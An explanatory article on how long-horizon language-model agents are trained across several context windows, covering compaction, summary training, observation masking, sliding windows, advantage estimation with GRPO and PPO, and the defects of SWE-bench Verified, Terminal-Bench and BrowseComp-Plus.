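# How Long-Horizon Agents Are Trained Across Several Context Windows

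## Why agent training outgrows a single context window

A long-horizon agent is a language model that works on one task over many steps, such as repairing a bug in a large codebase or answering a question that takes dozens of searches. At each step the model runs a command, opens a file or queries a search engine, and reads the result. But a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the record of a long task can outgrow that limit before the task ends. Developers have several ways to let the work continue, such as replacing the old record with a summary. Since 2025 researchers have also trained models using these methods, so that they practice carrying a task from one context window to the next.

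### The agent loop

Language models process text as tokens, which are numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word. The context window is the text, counted in tokens, that a model can read and write in one call. Input and output share the window, so a long prompt leaves less room for the answer. The context limit is the maximum window length that a training run or product allows, and developers often set it well below what the model supports.

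Software called the harness connects the model to its tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from the instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request. The model then writes either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a directory. If it writes a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model answers without calling a tool. Each prompt therefore contains the whole of the previous one plus the latest tool call and its output.

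Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, a method for training agents that summarise their own history, write the context before step t as

hₜ = (I, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

where I is the instructions, each a is something the model wrote and each o is what the environment returned.

An agent's history gets long quickly. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug-fixing tasks, the agents that Jiang and colleagues trained made roughly 150 tool calls per task. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, counting the model's reasoning, the call and the output, the history reaches 150,000 tokens after 150 steps. The context limit in those training runs was 32,000 tokens. Real steps vary a lot in length, since a failed command may return one line and a big source file may take up thousands of tokens.

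Research agents fill a window in fewer steps. In the standard set-up of *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such agents, each search returns five results of up to 512 tokens each, or up to 2,560 tokens in total. At that maximum, the thirteenth search overflows a window of 32,768 tokens even if the model writes nothing, and a hundred searches return 256,000 tokens. Each result contains only the opening of a document, and the documents average over 5,000 words.

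Some published figures are larger still because they measure how much text is processed rather than the length of the history. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for training Alibaba's Qwen models, describes rollouts that last hours, with hundreds of interactions and around a million tokens. That total counts the same text again each time the harness resends it.

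### How one score becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the first prompt to the final score. For coding tasks, the score usually comes from tests. In *SWE-Master* (2026), a recipe for training open coding models, a rollout scores 1 if the submitted code passes every test for its issue, and 0 otherwise. The model receives this final task reward only at the end, perhaps a hundred steps after the decision that determined it. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the text the model wrote in successful rollouts more likely. It doesn't train the model to produce the tool output, which the model didn't write.

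A success is more informative on a task the model nearly always fails than on one it nearly always solves. Each action is therefore judged by its advantage, which is how much better or worse it turned out than expected. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) estimates the expected reward from other attempts at the same task. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, sample eight rollouts per task. If two of the eight succeed, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting that average gives each success an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. The standard version also divides by the spread of the rewards in the group. *SWE-Master* omits that step and compares each rollout with the average of the others. Every token the model wrote in a rollout receives the same advantage, even if it was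 part of a wasted step. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. GRPO is simple because it needs no second network to estimate expected reward. But it cannot compute any advantage until the slowest attempt in the group has ended, and with agents that attempt can run far longer than the rest.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gets its expectation from a second network, called the critic, which learns to predict the eventual reward from the text so far. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, a method for training coding agents with summaries, use this approach. The basic quantity is the change in the critic's prediction from one token to the next:

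δₜ = rₜ + γV(xₜ₊₁) − V(xₜ)

Here xₜ is the context at token t, V is the critic's prediction, rₜ is any reward that arrives at that point (zero until the end of the task), and γ discounts later rewards. Say the critic predicts 0.4 just before the agent opens a certain file and 0.7 once its contents are in the context. With γ set to 1, opening the file gets a credit of 0.3, long before any test has run. PPO implementations usually add up these changes over the following tokens too, with less weight on the more distant ones:

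Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

This sum is called generalised advantage estimation, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weights fall. PPO requires training a second large network, the critic. Li and colleagues start theirs from a copy of the model and train it for 50 steps before reinforcement learning begins. With a critic, PPO can work with one rollout per task, so no attempt has to wait for other attempts at the same task, and different actions in the same rollout can receive different advantages. Working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later reward is called credit assignment, and how well PPO does it depends on the accuracy of the critic's predictions.

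### What happens at the limit

An agent without context management keeps its entire history in the prompt, and its rollout ends when it gives an answer or reaches its context limit. The reference agent in *ACM* (2026), a paper on context management, has a limit of 128,000 tokens. Training limits are often lower because training requires several attempts at each task, and long attempts take a lot of compute. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) limits each rollout to 65,536 tokens and 60 turns in training, but allows 131,072 tokens and 150 turns in evaluation.

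An agent that hits the limit has normally submitted nothing, so it scores zero. Early in reinforcement learning in the *SWE-Master* experiments, the model sometimes kept writing and rewriting tests without submitting its fix, and about 20% of rollouts ran out of tokens or turns. The average reward fell, and eventually training collapsed. When the researchers ran the official tests on the code these rollouts had left behind, they found that about 24% of them had solved the issue but had been scored as failures.

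The researchers addressed this by submitting whatever code existed at the cut-off and giving half the usual reward if it passed. This gives credit for work that was already complete, but it doesn't help with a task that needs another hundred steps, because the model never takes those steps and so can't learn from them.

A related problem occurs in mathematical reasoning, where a single long answer can hit the limit even without tools. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that about 40% of answers initially exceeded a limit of 8,000 tokens. These answers scored zero and so received negative advantages, however sound their reasoning had been up to that point. Overall accuracy still rose during training, but accuracy among the answers that fit dropped sharply over the first 100 steps. This suggests that much of the early gain came from learning to write shorter answers,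 which is nearly the opposite of what a long-horizon agent is meant to learn.

Ordinary bug fixing perhaps outgrows a single context window less often than the arithmetic suggests. Most of the solved issues in the *SWE-Master* training data took between 20 and 60 turns, and only about 5% of the successful runs went beyond 80,000 tokens or 100 turns. The need for more than one window comes more from the larger jobs that developers now want agents to do. Wang and colleagues list building a whole repository, reimplementing an existing system and refactoring across an entire codebase. A model trained only on rollouts that fit in one window gets no useful signal about how to do the later parts of such a job.

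Developers have four main responses:

- A longer window postpones the limit, as in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where the second stage of training raised it from 65,000 to 131,000 tokens.
- Compaction replaces earlier history with a shorter version, usually a summary, so that the same rollout can continue.
- Context folding opens a branch for a subtask and, when the branch ends, keeps only a short result in the main context, which let the agent in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) work in a tenth of the window that the long-context baseline had.
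- A context reset starts an empty window that receives only instructions and a handoff, such as notes or files from the earlier work.

Only the longer window keeps everything in context. Li and colleagues object that it takes a lot of compute and that models use information less effectively in very long contexts. A large enough task will still exceed it.

### The benchmarks and their faults

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from a few benchmarks, and all of them have known defects.

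SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems drawn from real issues in open-source Python projects. The agent sees the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. To pass, its change must fix the issue without breaking anything else that the tests cover.

OpenAI released this set in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, for reasons given in its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers reviewed 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Those roughly 82 problems make up 16% of the full set, and nobody audited the other 362. Some tests required a particular function name that the issue never mentioned, and others checked for features that the issue didn't ask for. OpenAI also found that all the frontier models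 it tested could reproduce the fix or the exact wording of some problems, so they had evidently seen them in training. It recommended a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which it has since audited in a similar way.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified can still support a comparison between two versions of the same model within one paper, since both are graded with the same faulty tests, but the scores don't measure frontier capability.

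Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks for agents. Version 2.1 repaired 28 of them (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Some relied on outside software that had changed since the release. Others allowed too little time or computing resources for a valid solution, or had instructions that didn't match their tests. The instructions for one task specified PostgreSQL, a database language, but its tests expected the output of another. Scores rose by up to 12 percentage points after the repairs, but Buchanan, Linderman and Re found in *Benchmarks as Software* that the ranking of 19 agents barely changed.

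The harness result is more worrying for anyone comparing papers. With the OpenAI model held fixed, switching from the Codex harness to Terminus-2 lowered scores by up to 29.9 points, and a larger budget per task closed the gap. A difference of a few points between two papers could easily come from the harness or the time budget.

BrowseComp-Plus has 830 questions that require a lot of searching but have short answers that are easy to check. Agents search a fixed collection of 100,195 documents instead of the live web, so they all have the same material to find. A language model then compares each agent's final answer with the reference. *FineVerify* (2026) lists 10 errors in a subset of 200 questions, either inconsistencies in a question and its answer or questions with more than one right answer. The reviewers checked only cases that an automatic method had flagged, so the subset may contain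 more errors.

Papers also use different parts of these sets. Li and colleagues evaluate on 200 randomly chosen problems from SWE-bench Verified, while Jiang and colleagues use all 500. On BrowseComp-Plus, Jiang and colleagues train on 300 questions and test on 150 others, so even their untrained baseline isn't directly comparable with a score on the full set of 830.

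## What happens when a training run reaches the context limit

CompactionRL (Li et al.) and RECAP (Jiang et al.) use compaction during reinforcement learning as well as in evaluation, so their models are trained to write summaries and to work from them.

### One compaction, step by step

The harness checks the length of the history between steps. In CompactionRL, it starts a compaction when

C − |hₜ| < T

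Here C is the context limit, |hₜ| is the number of tokens in the history, and T is a fixed threshold. With a limit of 80,000 tokens and a threshold of 10,240, compaction starts once the history is longer than 69,760 tokens. RECAP's equivalent rule starts compaction when the history reaches a set length. In both cases the harness triggers compaction, whereas some other methods train the model to choose when to compact.

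The harness has to start compaction before the window is full, because the model writes the summary in the same window as the history it is summarising. Li and colleagues trigger compaction when the remaining space falls below the length of the longest response they allow. This may reserve more space than a summary needs. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, summaries averaged from about 470 to 1,800 tokens, depending on the task and the training method. But the extra space also leaves room for a step that goes past the threshold. If a history of 69,000 tokens in an 80,000-token window doesn't trigger compaction and the next step adds 5,000 tokens, only 6,000 remain for the summary. Limits on tool output reduce how much a single step can add. Jiang and colleagues return at most the first 4,096 tokens of a document, and when they shorten long shell output they keep its first and last 3,000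 characters.

Next, the harness appends a fixed request for a summary to the end of the history. Li and colleagues' request restates the original task and lists nine things to include, such as files examined or changed, errors, pending tasks and current work. They also ask for exact commands and error text where those details matter. Jiang and colleagues use a shorter request for progress, key decisions, constraints and next steps, and describe the summary as a handoff to another agent.

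The model being trained writes this summary, so the final task reward can shape its summaries as well as its actions. *Glasseek* (2026), a recipe for training search agents, also compacts its context at a length threshold, but it writes the summary in a separate call and leaves the summary's tokens out of training.

Finally, the harness builds a new context. In RECAP this is

h̃ₜ = (I, mₜ, aₜ₋ₖ, oₜ₋ₖ, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

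where I is the instructions, mₜ is the summary, and the other terms are the last k steps, which the harness copies word for word. All other history leaves the context. The agent's files stay as they were, so it can still reopen a source file that the summary doesn't mention. If the new context fills up too, the next summary covers the previous summary as well as the newer steps. A detail from the first window therefore has to survive every later summary to reach the last window.

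CompactionRL's formula is almost the same, but it has no separate term for the user's original request. Instead, the summary has a section for it. But the paper's outline of a compacted run puts the initial prompt before the summary, so the harness may keep the request word for word in practice.

Li and colleagues treat each response and the output that follows it as an indivisible step, so the cut never falls between a tool call and its result. If the recent steps began with a bare output such as "3 failed", the model wouldn't know which tests had failed or which version of the code they had run on. If it saw a call without its output, it couldn't tell whether the command had worked and might repeat one that had already changed the files.

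| Setting | Li and colleagues, CompactionRL | Jiang and colleagues, RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained | GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Context limit | 64k (Flash), 80k (Air) | 32k |
| Trigger | Fewer than 10,240 tokens remaining | History reaches a set length |
| Recent steps kept (k) | 2, or fewer if they don't fit | 1 |
| Maximum compactions | 3 | 3 |
| Longest single response | 10,240 tokens | 8,192 tokens |

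The exact compaction settings seem to matter less than having compaction at all. Li and colleagues varied the settings while evaluating their trained GLM-4.5-Air model on their 200 SWE-bench Verified problems. The model solved 59.1% with no compaction, 65.3% with at most one and 66.4% with at most three. It solved 66.0% when it kept no recent steps and 66.4% when it kept two, a difference within the noise. Cutting the limit from 80k to 32k lowered the score by 3.4 points. However, these problems may not test the settings very hard, since runs in a separate experiment with GLM-4.7-Flash compacted only about once on average. The scores are therefore weak evidence about tasks that need all three compactions.

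### A 250,000-token task under an 80,000-token limit

Suppose a task would produce 250,000 tokens of history, including the initial prompt, if the harness never removed anything. The context limit is 80,000 tokens, compaction starts when 10,240 tokens remain, and each rebuilt context is about 6,000 tokens. For simplicity, assume compaction starts exactly at that threshold each time.

| Window | Length at start | New history added | Length at end | Total history so far |
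|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 69,760 | 69,760, first compaction | 69,760 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 63,760 | 69,760, second compaction | 133,520 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 63,760 | 69,760, third compaction | 197,280 |
| 4 | 6,000 | 52,720 | 58,720, task ends | 250,000 |

The task takes three compactions, the most that CompactionRL allows, and ends with 21,280 tokens to spare.

Li and colleagues describe this arrangement as an effective budget of up to four times the context limit, which would be 320,000 tokens. The usable total is smaller. The first three windows each stop 10,240 tokens early to leave room for the summary, and the last three each start with 6,000 tokens of instructions, summary and repeated steps. With n compactions and a rebuilt context of B tokens, the usable total is

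(n + 1)C − n(T + B)

or 4 × 80,000 − 3 × 16,240 = 271,280 tokens. A 300,000-token task would hit the limit in its fourth window and end there, just as it would in a run without compaction. RECAP's settings couldn't hold even the 250,000-token task, since four windows of 32,000 tokens come to 128,000 before any deductions.

Keeping more of the recent history word for word reduces the usable total further. Pi, the coding agent in Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026), keeps about 20,000 tokens of recent messages by default, or roughly 5 to 20 turns. If keeping that many brought the rebuilt context in this example to 25,000 tokens, the usable total would fall to 214,280, too few to finish the task.

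### Rewriting the memory at every turn

*MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to rewrite its memory at every turn rather than waiting for the context window to fill. The model writes an "internal state", which contains its reasoning and whatever it needs to remember, followed by a search query. The harness adds the search result. On the next turn, the model reads all three and writes a new state and query. The harness then deletes the old state, query and result.

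The context therefore holds at most two states, two queries and one result, plus the task prompt. Nothing the model read or wrote in earlier turns stays in the context word for word. The model can't see how many turns it has taken, so the harness puts the number of turns remaining at the top of each result.

Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on tasks that combined two questions, then tested it on tasks that combined up to sixteen. Its longest context grew only from 640 tokens with two questions to 1,040 with sixteen. On the sixteen-question tasks, it answered 1.97 questions correctly on average, compared with 0.57 for an untrained model twice its size. But it still got about fourteen questions wrong, and its average was barely higher than the 1.87 it reached on eight-question tasks. The experiment shows that memory can stay small as a task grows, but it doesn't show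 that the model can keep track of everything it needs.

One possible weakness of this design is that the model rewrites its memory every turn, which gives it many more opportunities to lose something. If each rewrite had a 99% chance of preserving a particular fact, the fact would have a 97% chance of surviving three compactions, but only a 22% chance of surviving 150 turns of rewriting. The real odds will differ, since updating a short memory is probably easier than summarising 70,000 tokens, and training should teach the model which facts matter.

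The constant deletions also complicate training. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually assume that a rollout is one continuous text in which each token is generated with all the earlier ones in context. In MEM1, most of the earlier text is already gone by the time the model writes a given token. Zhou and colleagues therefore join the turns into one long sequence and block each token from attending to text that was no longer in the context when the model wrote it.

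The paper acknowledges that this doesn't quite reproduce the original conditions. Models track each token's position, and a state has one position when the model writes it and another when the model reads it back at the start of the next turn. Keeping two copies of every state would fix this but slow training significantly.

### Hiding old tool outputs

Most of a coding agent's history is tool output, so another approach removes only that and leaves the model's own writing in place. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, found that tool output made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent. They studied observation masking, which keeps the outputs from the last M turns and replaces each older one with a short placeholder. When the model is about to write step t, the output it sees for an earlier step i is

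o′ᵢ = oᵢ if i ≥ t − M, and otherwise a placeholder

With masking, the model keeps all of its reasoning and actions but only the M most recent tool outputs. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, 840 of them from tools, then masking with M = 10 shrinks a 150-step history from 150,000 tokens to about 32,000, plus the placeholders. Each step still permanently adds 160 tokens, so the history keeps growing, but more slowly. A summary can limit the history's length because it also replaces the model's own writing.

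Lindenbauer and colleagues compared masking with summaries on SWE-bench Verified, using five model configurations and no extra training. Both methods cut costs by about half in most configurations, and neither was consistently better at solving problems. Qwen3-Coder 480B solved 54.8% with masking, 53.8% with summaries and 53.4% with its full history. Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode did worse with either method, solving 36.4% with masking and 31.4% with summaries, compared with 40.4% with its full history.

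These differences between models make it hard to generalise from any one result. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) points out that researchers typically test a new context method on a single model, although the method's value depends on the model's strength and window size.

A sliding window works in a similar way but removes outputs in batches. *Beyond Turn Limits* (Tang, Xiang et al., 2025) uses one to train and run a search agent called DeepMiner. In the paper's tests, tool outputs were typically five to ten times longer than the model's own responses and mostly affected only the decision right after them. Once five outputs have built up, the harness starts replacing the oldest, three at a time. The model's reasoning and tool calls stay in the context. This allows nearly 100 turns in a 32,000-token window, compared with 10 to 15 when the harness keeps everything.

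Each placeholder contains an instruction to rerun the tool if the model needs the output again. Rerunning works well for a search over fixed documents. In a coding task, the same command may give a different result after the agent has edited the files, and running a slow test suite again adds a long delay.

Training has to match what the model actually saw. When DeepMiner writes its twentieth response, for example, its first fifteen tool outputs are already hidden. If the training step showed the full history, it would adjust that response for a context the model never had. Tang and colleagues therefore split each rollout into several training sequences, one for each position of the window, and train each response only in the sequence that matches its original context. A rollout with T tool calls, a window of W outputs and a slide of S becomes

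K = ⌊(T − W) / S⌋ + 1

sequences. With 60 tool calls, a window of 5 and a slide of 3, that makes 19. *Glasseek* handles compaction on the same principle, by recording the context that was visible when the model wrote each token.

The sliding window can help even without training. Tang and colleagues tested it with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-search questions for agents. With a 32,000-token limit, the model scored 33.3% with the sliding window, 9.0% with its full history and 10.0% with an external summariser. At 128,000 tokens, the full-history score rose to 30.3% and the summariser's to 31.6%. The paper gives few details of the summariser, so its low score at 32,000 tokens is weak evidence against compaction in general.

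Tang and colleagues also object that developers can't train a summariser together with the agent. That may be true of a separate summarising model, but CompactionRL and RECAP avoid the problem by having the agent write its own summaries.

Other, weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. *LexiHorizon* (2026) also trained search agents, using a window over tool outputs. Reward rose steadily during training, while the number of tool calls rose and then levelled off. The paper explains this as old search results interfering with the model's decisions, but that is an inference from the training curves.

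*Agent-R1* (2025), a framework for training agents, compared three kinds of context under the same GRPO set-up. A sliding window did best, followed by the full history, while summaries did poorly. But the test used a small model and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems much shorter than the tasks these methods are meant for. The paper warns against reading the result as a general rejection of summaries.

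### What compaction does to cached computation

When a model processes a prompt, the server can store the intermediate results for each token in a cache. If the next prompt begins with exactly the same tokens, the server reuses those results and processes only what comes after them. This works well for the ordinary agent loop, which only adds to the end of the prompt.

After compaction, the prompt matches the cache only up to the point where the summary replaces the old history, so only the system prompt and tool descriptions can be reused. Earendil explains that the server has to process even the recent steps again, although their wording hasn't changed. The stored results for each token depend on all the tokens before it, and those are now different.

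The number of tokens the server must reprocess after each compaction depends on the size of the rebuilt context. In the 250,000-token example, it is at most 6,000 each time, or 18,000 over the whole task. With Pi's longer tail, the server would reprocess over 20,000 each time. Later steps can use the cache as usual until the next compaction.

The compute needed to write the summary also varies. Li et al. and Jiang et al. add the summary request to the end of the existing history, so the server can reuse the computation it has stored for that history. Pi sends the older messages in a separate request with its own system prompt, so the server has to process them from scratch, but Pi can use a different model for the summary.

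Masking invalidates part of the cache more often. Each new step turns one more old output into a placeholder, and the server has to reprocess everything after it. With M = 10 and 1,000 tokens per step, the server reprocesses about 10,000 tokens at every step. Tang and colleagues remove three outputs at a time, so the server has to do this only once every three steps.

MEM1's context changes at every turn, so it can reuse little cached computation beyond the task prompt, but it also has very little text to reprocess. When Zhou and colleagues timed it with caching on, it took 6.5 seconds on two-question tasks, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary model of the same size, perhaps partly because it has to write out its memory again each turn. On sixteen-question tasks, it took 8.7 seconds and the ordinary model took 15.5.

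## How one final reward trains several context windows

A compacted rollout gives the training algorithm several contexts but only one score. Suppose an agent writes 6,000 tokens of reasoning and tool calls before its window fills, then a 1,000-token summary, then another 3,000 tokens in the new window, and its code passes the tests. These figures leave out tool output, which the model doesn't train on. The agent submitted its fix in the second window, but it may have found the bug in the first, and a poor summary could have kept it from finishing.

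Training treats this rollout as three segments: the work before compaction, the writing of the summary, and the work that follows. ReSum-GRPO, SUPO and CompactionRL all split rollouts roughly this way. They differ in whether they train on the summary and in how they turn the final reward into an advantage for each segment.

### Why every segment can use the same reward

Lu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management*, introduce SUPO and prove that this split loses nothing in principle. The probability of a whole rollout is the product of the probabilities of everything the model wrote and everything the environment returned. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Training then asks how a small change in the model's weights would affect each term. The environment's terms drop out, because the weights have no influence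 on what a search engine returns for a given query. The harness's rule for rebuilding the context drops out for the same reason. That leaves

∇J = E[ R · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | cₜ) ]

Here J is the average reward, E is an average over rollouts, and R is the final task reward of one rollout. The model's output at step t is aₜ, which may be a tool call or a summary, and π(aₜ | cₜ) is the probability of that output given cₜ, the model's context at that step. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which to change the weights.

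The sum runs over every step in every window. Within one window the context only grows, so training software can process the whole window as a single sequence, as it would an ordinary rollout. It then adds up the results from all the windows. The software therefore treats a rollout with two compactions as three ordinary rollouts with the same reward, two of which have a summary in their prompts.

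This formula is exact only as an average over many rollouts. In a single rollout, the agent may do careful work in the first window, leave the key finding out of its summary and then fail. The failure counts against the careful work as much as against the summary. Careful work should still succeed more often than careless work, so the errors average out, but that can take many compute-intensive rollouts.

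### ReSum-GRPO: one advantage for all segments

*ReSum* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026; first released in September 2025) trains web-search agents that get their summaries from a separate model. This model, ReSumTool-30B, is Alibaba's Qwen3-30B fine-tuned on over 9,000 pairs of conversations and summaries, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the teacher. Because it stays fixed during reinforcement learning, it counts as part of the environment in the formula, and the example rollout has only two trained segments, of 6,000 and 3,000 tokens.

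A language model compares the agent's final answer with the reference and gives a reward of 1 or 0. If the agent breaks the required output format at any point, the rollout ends with a reward of 0. Wu and colleagues use standard GRPO, which calculates a rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. They then copy this advantage to all of the rollout's segments, which they call advantage broadcasting. With two successes in eight attempts, every segment of a successful rollout gets an advantage of about 1.73, and every segment of a failed one gets about −0.58. A rollout that never compacts has only one segment, so it trains as in ordinary GRPO.

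The researchers trained three sizes of an agent called WebSailor on 1,000 questions, with a context limit of 32,000 tokens. They also trained the same agents with ordinary GRPO, without summaries, and turned summaries on only for the evaluation. This separates the benefit of having summaries from the benefit of training with them. The table gives average accuracy on BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, and GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants.

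| Training and evaluation | 3B agent | 7B agent | 30B agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training, no summaries | 12.4% | 16.9% | 27.2% |
| No further training, summaries on | 18.6% | 22.2% | 29.1% |
| Ordinary GRPO, summaries on | 21.4% | 23.7% | 30.9% |
| ReSum-GRPO, summaries on | 22.5% | 27.3% | 33.4% |

Summaries alone added 4.5 points on average. Ordinary GRPO added another 2.0 points, and including summaries in the training added 2.4 more. The paper's abstract reports a further gain of 8.2% from ReSum-GRPO, but the scores in the paper's tables show a gain of 4.4 points over untrained agents with summaries.

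Wu and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that ordinary GRPO fails to teach agents to reason from summaries. On BrowseComp-zh, GRPO-trained agents with summaries beat untrained agents with summaries by 3.6 to 8.2 points, depending on model size. On GAIA, the trained 7B agent scored 3.3 points lower than the untrained one. ReSum-GRPO did better than ordinary GRPO in seven of the nine comparisons, tied in one and was slightly worse in one. The paper reports no measure of spread, and its GAIA test has only 103 questions, so the small differences are weak evidence.

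ReSum-GRPO took about 1.5 times as long to train, because rollouts that would have ended at the context limit kept going. The researchers also trained the 30B agent to rewrite its memory at every turn, as in MEM1. That agent did slightly better on BrowseComp (19.5% against 18.3%), but used nearly three times as many tokens and scored 12.8 points lower on GAIA.

### SUPO: training the summaries too

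In SUPO, the agent writes its own summaries, and these receive the same advantage as the rest of its output. All 10,000 tokens in the example are therefore trained on the final result. Each training sequence contains the task work from one context window and the summary written at the end of that window.

The harness starts compaction at 95% of the window length, and the new context contains only the original prompt and the summary. When a step goes over the threshold, the harness removes it before prompting for the summary. Lu and colleagues do this because a long tool output could otherwise leave too little room for the summary. But the tool has already run by then. In a search task, this wastes at most a query or a page visit, but a coding agent may have just edited a file, and the summary wouldn't mention the edit.

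#### Counting rollouts rather than segments

SUPO uses the same advantage formula as ReSum-GRPO, and its researchers also tested averaging rewards over windows instead of rollouts. If one of four rollouts succeeds after using three windows, while the other three fail within a single window, the average reward is 0.25 when each rollout counts once. When each window counts separately, it is 3/6, or 0.5. The successful rollout's advantage, before dividing by the spread, then falls from 0.75 to 0.5 because it used more windows. This weakens the signal from long successful rollouts, which long-horizon training is meant to encourage.

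Counting segments lowered accuracy from 53.0% to 49.0% on BrowseComp-Plus and from 47.7% to 42.1% on CodeGym, a set of synthetic tasks that the agent solves by calling functions. Lu and colleagues conjecture that weaker advantages for long successes explain the difference.

#### Ignoring rollouts that run out of room

A SUPO rollout may take at most 100 steps and a fixed number of summaries. If it reaches either limit without an answer, SUPO leaves it out of the update. If included, it would count as a failure, and training would discourage everything in it, possibly including several good summaries.

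Without this rule, more and more rollouts finished in one window, and the success rate among those that used summaries fell to zero. On BrowseComp-Plus, final accuracy dropped from 53.0% to 44.0%, and the average number of tool calls fell from 19.2 to 10.7. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers stopped the run without the rule after three passes through the training data instead of five. A downside of the rule is that it doesn't penalize an agent for wandering without ever answering.

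#### Results

The paper appeared at the ACL conference under a new title, *Beyond the Context Window* (2026). Lu and colleagues' poster for that version adds an experiment on SWE-bench Verified.

| Benchmark | GRPO budget | SUPO budget | GRPO accuracy | SUPO accuracy | Tool calls, GRPO / SUPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGym | 1 × 32k | 8 × 4k | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.1 / 54.7 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 1 × 64k | 3 × 64k | 39.0% | 53.0% | 6.7 / 19.2 |
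| SWE-bench Verified | 1 × 32k | 10 × 32k | 48.0% | 55.0% | 27.8 / 74.9 |

Only CodeGym gives SUPO and GRPO the same total token budget. SUPO scored 3.2 points higher there with a context window one-eighth the size, but that is a difference of four problems out of 128. The larger gains came where SUPO could use three or ten times as many tokens as GRPO. Those gains show that a model can learn to make good use of extra windows, but they don't separate the benefit of training from the benefit of more tokens. BrowseComp-Plus also has only 100 test questions, so each score has a sampling error of about five points.

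A further test on BrowseComp-Plus partly addresses this. Lu and colleagues let each of their trained models, and the untrained one, use up to 23 summaries. Summaries helped even the untrained model, but SUPO reached the highest accuracy, 60.0%. It had trained with at most two summaries per rollout, so what it learned carried over to much longer runs.

The summaries also improved, at least in the examples the paper prints. One CodeGym task asks the agent to count pairs of students in which the second is taller, by calling a comparison function for each pair. Before training, the summary gave the count so far but not which pairs the agent had already compared, so the agent couldn't continue from the right place in the next window. After training, the summary also gave the last pair compared and the next one to try. The reward doesn't specifically score this detail, but the model could learn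 to include it because rollouts with usable summaries succeeded more often.

#### Is a summary an ordinary action?

*FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) argues that summaries should not be trained like any other action. A summary determines what the agent knows about its past, so the contexts the model learns from change as its summaries change during training. According to the paper, this violates a basic assumption of reinforcement learning.

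I think the formula already answers part of this objection.

Choosing a search query also changes what the agent reads next, and the formula covers any such effect as long as training uses the contexts the model actually had. The objection is stronger as a practical warning, because a small change in how a model summarises alters every later context in the rollout, which could make training unstable. SUPO's summaries collapsed without its masking rule, which shows that they can be fragile.

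### CompactionRL: one rollout at a time

ReSum-GRPO and SUPO are versions of GRPO, so they must wait for the slowest attempt in each group. Compaction makes the wait longer, because one attempt may stop after a single window while another goes through four. CompactionRL avoids this wait by using PPO with a critic.

This part of the design follows *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from an overlapping team. Its method, SAO, is for asynchronous training, where some machines keep generating rollouts while others update the model. Waiting for the slowest of several rollouts slows training and can also make it less accurate, because the model may have gone through several updates by then, and the finished rollouts come from an outdated version. SAO instead samples one rollout per task and trains on it as soon as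 it ends.

With no group to provide an average, everything depends on the critic. Hou and colleagues train it on a large amount of data before reinforcement learning starts, then update it twice for each update of the model. They also freeze its attention layers, which had been the main source of instability. When computing advantages, they skip over tool output:

δ = rₜ + γV(start of next action) − V(end of current action)

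Training compares the critic's prediction at the end of one action with its prediction at the start of the next, when the tool output is already in the context. The critic makes no predictions partway through text the model didn't write, such as a log file.

SAO also ignores any token whose probability has changed too much since the model wrote it. In the coding runs, a token counts only if its current probability is between 0.2 and 4 times the original.

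On SWE-bench Verified, SAO raised the score of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 23.0% to 29.8%, while GRPO with the same token filter reached 27.0%. The two methods scored about the same for roughly the first 400 training steps, and then SAO moved ahead. In the mathematics experiments, most of the improvement over standard GRPO came from the filter rather than from single rollouts. On AIME 2025, for example, standard GRPO scored 84.2%, GRPO with the filter 93.5% and SAO 97.3%.

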